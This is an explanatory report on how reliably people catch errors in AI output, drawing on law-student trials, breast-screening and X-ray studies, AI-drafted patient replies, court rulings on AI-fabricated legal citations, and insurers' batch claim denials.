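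A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the unaided students had too little time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the source packet was only 12 pages and that these students used 69 of their 75 minutes on average. The reply does not settle the objection, because an average that close to the limit may mean many students ran out of time.

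The revision task comes closest to professional review, since each student had to decide which of the AI's changes to accept. Weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted rewording that made careful sentences vaguer, but calls this speculation. The decline may also be regression to the mean, since memos that score highly partly by luck tend to score lower the second time, regardless of the revisions. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

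### Students who checked an AI's advice on court cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate in law. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys review requests for these judgments in debt cases, checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of four minutes. The researchers built an AI assistant that says whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the passages in the filings that support its answer.

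They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, with help from one of the court's attorneys, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The AI's mistakes were its own, not planted. Students with the assistant were more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The averages below cover the seven requirements in the study:

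| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| AI assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, a much better result than the one for patient messages, although they also accepted some wrong advice on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. But their checking added little overall, as the last two rows of the table show. The AI made about seven mistakes per 100 decisions, and the students who used it finished with about six. If they corrected more than half of the seven, they must also have got at least two decisions wrong where the AI had been right. Some of these may have been decisions they never reached, because the software marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out.

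A catch rate alone would not show this, because a reviewer can find most of a tool's errors and still be barely more accurate than the tool, if the tool is usually right and the reviewer sometimes overrules it wrongly. The comparison is also close enough that errors in the answer key could affect the result. Law students produced the key by majority vote, and before the vote, pairs of them disagreed on up to 12% of cases for some requirements.

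The assistant also helped students find defects in the filings themselves. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed. Unaided students noticed 11 of these and assisted students noticed 17. Of 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, unaided students noticed eight and assisted students noticed nine.

The quotations may explain why the students caught so many of the AI's mistakes. A student who doubted a payment date could read the sentence it came from without searching about 55 pages of filings. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in an experiment with 206 law students, that highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI-written summaries made no difference. But Worledge and colleagues did not test their assistant without its quotations, so their trial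 can't show how much the quotations helped.

### The missing experiment on practising lawyers

There appears to be no published experiment that plants errors in AI drafts and counts how many of them practising lawyers catch. In the closest measurement of professionals, which did not involve AI, Worledge and colleagues audited 92 cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment and found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on those grounds. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that busy legal professionals miss serious errors in documents written by people, so an AI-assisted reviewer could miss some errors and still do better.

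Schwarcz considers upper-level students good proxies for lawyers in their first or second year of practice. If so, the student trials are reasonable evidence about junior lawyers checking a draft against a limited set of documents. They are much weaker evidence about searching for missing precedents, because the researchers in Minnesota and Los Angeles supplied every source the students needed. The students also had no client to lose and no judge to punish them, which may have made them less careful than a lawyer would be. But they had a fixed period set aside for the task, which a lawyer facing a filing deadline may not have.

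Experience could improve or worsen the results. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI because judging other people's drafts is a large part of their job. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, experience helped, but the most experienced readers still followed many wrong suggestions.

Schwarcz says cost has kept him from testing practising lawyers, since a trial would need about 100 of them for three hours each. At an assumed $400 an hour, that is $120,000. Liu and colleagues' 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, which contain planted citation errors, could supply some of the material, at 13 excerpts per lawyer. These excerpts would test how well lawyers catch bad citations, but testing whether they notice that a brief omits a controlling case would require new material.

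## AI in working hospitals: screening, X-ray reports and patient messages

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together on large numbers of real cases. Among image-reading tasks, Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because both have randomised trials of AI. However, the screening results do not show that doctors can safely approve AI output item by item, because the radiologists in these studies did not work that way.

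### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022 to either this double reading or an AI-supported alternative.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were instructed to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading. For the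 1.2% of mammograms with the very highest scores, they were to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the other group's 109,692. This saving came from dropping the second reading for more than nine in ten women, not from faster checking.

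Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the very highest scores. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision, since recalling all of these women would have caused many more false alarms. But the recall rate alone doesn't show how many of the 400 or so women who weren't recalled had a cancer that the software had correctly flagged.

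Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These are screening's closest measure of escaped errors, although some grow quickly after a mammogram that really was clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

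Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but the interval cancers suggest a smaller improvement. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm, though chance may explain some of the difference. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the increase in detection as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since finding such a tumour a few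 years early can make treatment easier, but only later screening rounds can confirm it.

### The German study

PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each case whether to use the usual viewing software or a viewer with AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI viewer.

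The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 56.7% of the total, as "normal". It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged one of these clear, the software displayed a warning with the suspect area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
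|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The German rates depend on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms that their worklist already showed as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection and recall rates were about 8% and 16% higher. After adjustment, its detection rate was 17.6% higher and its recall rate was 2.5% lower. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. Still, the result is best read as weaker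 evidence that supports the Swedish trial. Researchers from Vara, which makes the software, also worked on the study.

The safety net probably accounts for most of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.78 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cases anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct, because the study followed women for as little as 200 days. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

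### Why screening with AI differs from approving AI work

In both programmes, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The Swedish radiologists read the images before turning on the AI's marks, and the German radiologists had to give their own verdict before any warning appeared. Someone reviewing an AI draft instead starts from the AI's conclusion and looks for reasons to reject it. With the German warnings, the software checks the radiologist's work rather than the reverse, and the radiologist only has to decide whether a specific warning is right.

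However, the radiologists' judgements were not fully independent of the AI. Those in Sweden saw the risk score before they started reading, and those in Germany could see the "normal" tags. Hernström and colleagues showed the score first because they hoped radiologists would overlook fewer cancers on high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists could not see the AI's results. A high AI score could still send a mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

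The German data offer weak evidence that the tags made radiologists less watchful. Among mammograms that the software classed as normal, radiologists found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the comparison group. Taib's laboratory readers also missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. But the German figures rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use. They also recalled slightly more women with mammograms classed as normal in the AI group, which counts against the idea that they had stopped checking these images.

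Human checking of mammograms the AI had tagged "normal" accounted for 1,905 of the 11,603 recalls in the AI group but only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read these mammograms. Compared with the group without AI, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower, with 56.7% fewer readings. This scenario is hypothetical, and a programme that adopted it would lose the human readings that revealed the 20 cancers the AI had missed.

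### AI-drafted X-ray reports

The study by Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, is closer to item-by-item approval, because the radiologists started from complete AI drafts. It covers 23,960 X-rays. The radiologists read half of them with drafts and the other half shortly before they began using drafts. The drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray, or 15.5%, though the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts did not get faster, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the saving.

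The radiologists edited the AI drafts heavily. Their changes amounted to 31% of the draft's word count on a typical chest X-ray and 63% on other X-rays. Colleagues blindly graded 800 reports, half of them begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or in the kinds of error. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 written without.

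These checks would probably reveal a large fall in quality but would probably not reveal a rise in rare, serious errors. Suppose 1% of ordinary reports contain a serious error and AI drafts double that to 2%. The two samples of 400 would contain about four and eight such errors, and a standard statistical test would detect the doubling only about one time in five. The graders also agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of the reports. Because they were assessing a finished report, they could overlook the same faint finding as its author.

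The number of corrections is even less informative. If radiologists' day-to-day error rate is 3–5%, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, each set of 11,980 reports contains about 360 to 600 errors, of which radiologists formally corrected 16 or 17. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the drafts contained before editing, so the share that radiologists caught is unknown. The result may be explained as well by good drafts as by good checking. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* covers a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

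*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* makes a fairer comparison in one respect, because two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports that began as AI drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports before doctors used them, a safeguard many hospitals would struggle to afford.

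Northwestern's pneumothorax system flagged 78 of the 97,651 X-rays it screened, and radiologists' reports confirmed 56 of the flags. Judged against those reports, it caught 24 of the 33 cases it was meant to find. A flag was typically ready within 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the patient's clinical team. In one case, the emergency department discharged a patient with a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed, then called the patient back six hours later.

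The system sent no alerts to doctors, so the results show only what earlier warnings might have achieved. The AI was also scored against the radiologists' reports, so a pneumothorax that both missed would not count as an error for either. The system still looks useful as an alert, because it would have interrupted doctors only about once a day, and the nine X-rays it missed would have stayed in the normal queue for a radiologist to read.

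### Would AI drafts save doctors time on messages?

Replies to patients are harder to evaluate because a good answer can take many forms. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected about 146,000 messages primary care patients had sent through a hospital portal, along with the clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's own article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The study did not measure this directly. The hospital did not allow the researchers' models to answer live messages, and no clinician edited a draft for the study.

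The researchers trained models on 144,000 of the conversations and then scored AI-drafted replies to 700 other messages. For 300 of these messages, they had the reply a clinician had sent. For the other 400, of which 100 were partly synthetic, paid clinicians wrote the reply they would ideally give. Another AI model compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete.

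The best drafts scored about 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in edits. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24. The best AI drafts resembled a particular clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague's reply did. Much of the editing the score measures reflects disagreement between competent people rather than error.

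The 26% is a saving compared with deleting every sentence of a useless draft and then writing the whole reply, not compared with starting from a blank page. The averages for the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, imply that a clinician who wanted a ten-sentence reply would receive a draft of about 21 sentences, four of them usable. She would delete 17 and write six. That is faster than writing all ten only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes less than about a quarter as long as writing one. Dartmouth's warning is therefore plausible, but testing it still requires timing clinicians at work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told the university that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

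In practice, clinicians might edit less than the comparison predicts. The radiation oncologists who saw GPT-4's drafts stayed close to them, and doctors in the planted-error simulation sent many faulty drafts unchanged. Less editing would save time but would not improve the replies.

The drafts also tended to leave out questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the medication might require a change of diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Training on examples chosen to reflect what clinicians value raised the share of drafts that asked about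 symptoms to 29%.

Records from live use offer a better way to study editing. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* uses 146,681 patient messages at Stanford Health Care, each with the AI draft that clinicians received and the reply they sent. This dataset is separate from Dartmouth's, which is similar in size. It shows how clinicians edited the drafts but not which changes the drafts needed.

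### What makes screening a favourable case

A mammogram reading ends in a single decision, whether to recall the woman, so researchers can score the software and the radiologist on the same question and easily see where they disagree. Two clinicians can answer the same patient message in largely different ways and both be right, so a difference between an AI draft and a doctor's reply is little evidence of which is better.

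Screening programmes can also measure an AI system's accuracy before anyone relies on it, because they hold years of mammograms with known outcomes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, including those that appeared over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. But when the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found the data had changed enough to require new thresholds. Each hospital therefore needs to recheck accuracy figures that come from old cases.

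The software also needs checking after each update, because an update can bring it closer to radiologists' judgements without making it better at finding the cancers they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

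Later outcomes make it possible to notice this. Biopsies show whether a recall was justified, and cancer registries reveal cancers that screening did not find. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and separated those that had been clear from those with faint signs or a visible cancer. Such feedback is slow and requires very large numbers of women. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results were published in January 2026. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial could not establish whether AI reduced the rate. There may never be a comparable record of a bad reply to a patient.

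European screening also started with two radiologists reading each mammogram, so the Swedish programme could remove one reading for most women and still have a person examine every image in full. At Northwestern, a single radiologist signed each X-ray report, so any saving had to come from the time that radiologist spent typing the report or examining the image. Most lawyers and insurers' doctors are also the only reviewer, so any time they save has to come from their own work.

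## What court records show about lawyers' checking

Most lawyers file briefs that no one else has reviewed, but the opponent and the judge read them afterwards. If either finds a case that AI invented, the judge may write a decision about it. These decisions are the fullest public record of AI errors that lawyers failed to catch.

### What the database counts

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of rulings from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting the rulings in April 2025. The typical example is a citation to a case that doesn't exist, but entries also cover false quotations, real cases that the filing misdescribes, and overturned cases. Charlotin generally leaves out accusations that no court has confirmed. Some entries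 record no penalty beyond a warning.

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Before Charlotin started the project, such cases appeared two or three times a month. Fortune (2026) reported about five a day by May 2026.

Lawyers account for a minority of the cases in the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. People without a lawyer often don't know that AI can invent a case, and few have access to commercial legal databases, so their mistakes are weak evidence about professional review.

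The growth may have stopped. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. But decisions can take a while to reach the database. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, while later counts imply that courts had already issued about 1,630 of the decisions it now lists, so about 175 were still missing. A similar backlog in November would explain the entire apparent drop in the fourth quarter. The fall between the first and third quarters is more credible because those decisions have had longer to reach the database.

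### From Mata to Farris

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers representing a client with an injury claim against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

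Lawyers who avoid general chatbots can still get AI errors from specialist legal software. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on AI errors in *United States v. Farris*, in which the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Westlaw, one of the two main American legal databases. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of the errors that commercial legal research tools still make.

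A lawyer's trust in CoCounsel is easier to understand than trust in ChatGPT, because specialist tools like CoCounsel retrieve real legal sources before they answer. But a Westlaw customer can presumably also open the cited opinions in the same company's database, whereas the lawyers in *Mata* said their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions a similar case from October 2026, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which the person who wrote the court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

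A firm's training and policies don't guarantee that its lawyers will check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with rules on AI use and over 200 trained staff. When he learned that quotations his filing attributed to real cases didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A proper correction would have required him to read the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

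In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone similarly "corrected" a filing by deleting the invented cases but leaving the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The sum in the case, about $110,000, was the largest Vaquill found for any American entry involving a lawyer.

### Why the lawyers said they did not check

Liu and colleagues cite federal cases in New York, Kansas and New Mexico in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for their failure to check AI-generated citations carefully. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* lists other pressures that lawyers described, including heavy caseloads, unreliable co-counsel or staff, illness, and caring for relatives. In many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results.

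Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 American cases up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms were solo practices, another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers, and two had more than 1,000. The large share of small firms fits the complaints about time and support. However, small firms may also file more of the relevant lawsuits or use AI more, and the database can't show whether they check less than large firms do.

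These explanations come from people trying to persuade a judge to be lenient, so they are not neutral evidence. One Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern. Ignorance has become a less plausible excuse since *Mata*, and it can't explain repeat offenses. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court he would not cite invented cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence.

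Time pressure is a more believable explanation, but confirming that a case exists doesn't take long. If each lookup takes a minute, checking thirty citations takes half an hour, which costs $200 at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. Vaquill found that the median penalty or fee award was $3,000 in the 158 American lawyers' cases that recorded one. A lawyer who worried only about paying that sum would save money on average by skipping the lookups if the chance of having to pay was below one in 15. Most lawyers also risk losing clients and sometimes their licence, but many may think the chance of being caught is very small.

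### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of the model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, asking for documents like those that had caused trouble in court. They then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed, or if the case name and the reference belonged to different cases.

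The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The newer models also put more citations in each document, and the cases they cited were more obscure. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case by name, but has to look up an obscure one.

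Even the lowest of these rates is too high for a lawyer to skip checking citations. If each citation independently has a probability p of being invented, a brief with thirty citations has a 1 − (1 − p)³⁰ chance of containing at least one invented citation, which is 31% at the GPT-4o rate and 87% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Invented citations probably cluster in certain briefs, which would make both figures somewhat lower.

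All eight models were the default for free users of ChatGPT, so Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their conclusion in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* to free and low-cost models. The best models of 2026 invent far fewer citations, at least in a test on Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 statute sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. The worst small open models invented between 24% and 53%.

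Statutes are probably an easier test than case law. The sections of a legal code are numbered in sequence, so a guessed number often belongs to a real section, whereas a guessed case reference is unlikely to match the case name beside it. But a real section can still be the wrong one. When the leading models could search the statute book, the court had relied on only 39–61% of the sections they cited, although some of the others were related law that did not harm the answer.

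Demir's experiment tests for this kind of mistake in American case law. It uses 5,314 excerpts from judicial opinions in which a judge cited a case and stated its holding, the legal point the court decided. Demir removed the holding and asked AI models to pick it from a list. For 1,670 excerpts, the list didn't include the right holding, so the correct answer was that none of the options applied. Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38–86% of these excerpts. Even if models stop inventing cases, they can still cite real cases for points those cases don't support. The models tested were mostly inexpensive and had little or no time to reason, so the leading models would probably do better.

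### What the database cannot show

The database contains errors that escaped the lawyer's review and that someone else then caught. The number of recorded cases is the product of four quantities:

Recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with an invented case × share of those that lawyers miss × share of the misses that a court exposes

Nobody has measured how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, what share of the drafts contain an invented case, what share of those lawyers catch, or what share of the rest courts expose. Suppose that lawyers prepare a million filings a year with AI and that 5% of the drafts, or 50,000, contain an invented case. If lawyers catch 98% of these and courts expose 40% of the remaining 1,000, the database gains 400 cases. If lawyers catch only 60% and courts expose 2% of the remaining 20,000, it also gains 400. The number of cases in the database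 therefore can't, alone, show how well lawyers' review works.

The roughly fifteenfold rise in cases involving American lawyers between 2024 and 2025 is just as ambiguous, because wider AI use, worse checking and more alert judges could each have contributed. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

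It is also unclear how many errors the second check misses. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for invented cases, but Liu and colleagues note that judges consider both opponents and courts badly placed to find them. In default judgments, no opponent takes part. The database also contains signs of missed errors. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran his own checking software on the brief and found at least two fabrications. Another entry from that month lists an Indian judge as having relied on four invented cases.

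An audit of all filings would avoid these problems, and researchers have done something similar for science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone pointed to works that don't exist. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. No comparable audit of court filings appears to exist, partly because many American opinions are available only to subscribers.

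### Skipped checks and difficult checks

The effort needed to find a legal error depends on its type. The table lists the five types of citation error that Liu and colleagues identified in court filings, and then a sixth error, omitting a case.

| Error in the brief | What the reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the reference |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare the names |
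| The page number is wrong | Open the official version at that page |
| The quotation is false | Search the opinion for the words |
| The case does not support the point | Read the opinion and work out what the court held |
| A controlling case is missing | Research the question again |

An invented case is about the easiest error in the table to find, so when one appears in a signed brief, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up. A careless lookup can occasionally fail. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the reference given for a grand jury case leads to a real decision in an unrelated dispute. Free databases are incomplete, so a case missing from one may still exist. After *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis carried the text of an invented opinion for a few days because Judge Castel had attached it to his ruling. But a lawyer who tries to read each case before citing it will discover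 nearly all the invented ones.

The lawyers in these cases were therefore more like the Cigna doctors, who signed denials without opening the patient's file, than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who looked at the mammogram and still accepted a wrong suggestion. The court record is good evidence that some professionals skip an easy check even when their licence is at stake, but poor evidence of how many errors they would catch if they checked.

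That question matters most for misstated holdings, which take much longer to find. Competent lawyers can disagree about what a decision stands for, though not about whether it exists. Even a real case that seems to say the right thing may not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that support also depends on the source's jurisdiction, its date, the stage the case had reached, and whether the source is binding law or, for example, a dissenting opinion.

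According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support. These misstatements seem to be caught mostly alongside cruder errors. Of 50 consecutive entries from January 2026, 14 record misrepresented case law, and all 14 also record an invented case or a false quotation. Opponents and judges may start reading closely once they have found an obvious invention. Or a brief whose only fault is a misstated holding may look like ordinary human error, so the court never raises the subject of AI. Either way, the database probably misses most filings that contain only subtle errors.

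A lawyer who hasn't confirmed that a case exists can't have read it, so the briefs with invented cases probably weren't checked for misstated holdings either. Other lawyers may confirm that every cited case exists without reading the cases, particularly if software does the lookup. As models invent fewer cases, opponents and judges will less often have the easiest clue that nobody checked a brief. The number of recorded incidents could then fall even if misstated holdings remained just as common.

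## What insurance claims show about approval at high volume

Unlike a lawyer's brief, a denial signed by an insurer's doctor is usually read only by the patient, and most patients don't appeal. Insurers' doctors also sign off far more often than lawyers do, so their records show how sign-off can work when volume is very high and outside checks are rare.

### Sixty thousand denials in a month

Cigna's batch denials came from a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had recruited in 2010 to find savings, and his team listed the tests and procedures the company would pay for with each illness. Claims that didn't match the list went to a medical director to sign, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took ten seconds. This failure of review didn't require advanced AI, since PxDx only compared claims with a list.

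Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The doctor who signed Nick van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 in the same two months, so three people signed most of the roughly 300,000 denials.

Denying 60,000 claims takes 20 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds each. If doctors spent five minutes on each claim, which is still quick for reading a patient's file, the same work would take 5,000 hours, or a month for about 31 full-time doctors.

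These figures show that nobody checked the claims, but not how many denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified care that was unneeded or even harmful, and that Cigna had a right to refuse payment for it. Some of the mismatched claims must have been for such care, and nobody has published an audit of a random sample. Van Terheyden's claim was denied by mistake. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without the test. An independent doctor then read the record and found the test justified, seven months after van Terheyden had taken it.

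Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that, because the reviews came after treatment, no one lost care. The last point is true of treatment already given, but a patient who had to pay $350 for one blood test may hesitate to have another.

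Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let the case continue. He found that none of the six named patients had adequately pleaded a claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to amend it. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx lawsuit in Connecticut. The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

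### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, uses software called nH Predict for a harder task than matching codes. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the software for Medicare Advantage plans, which are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

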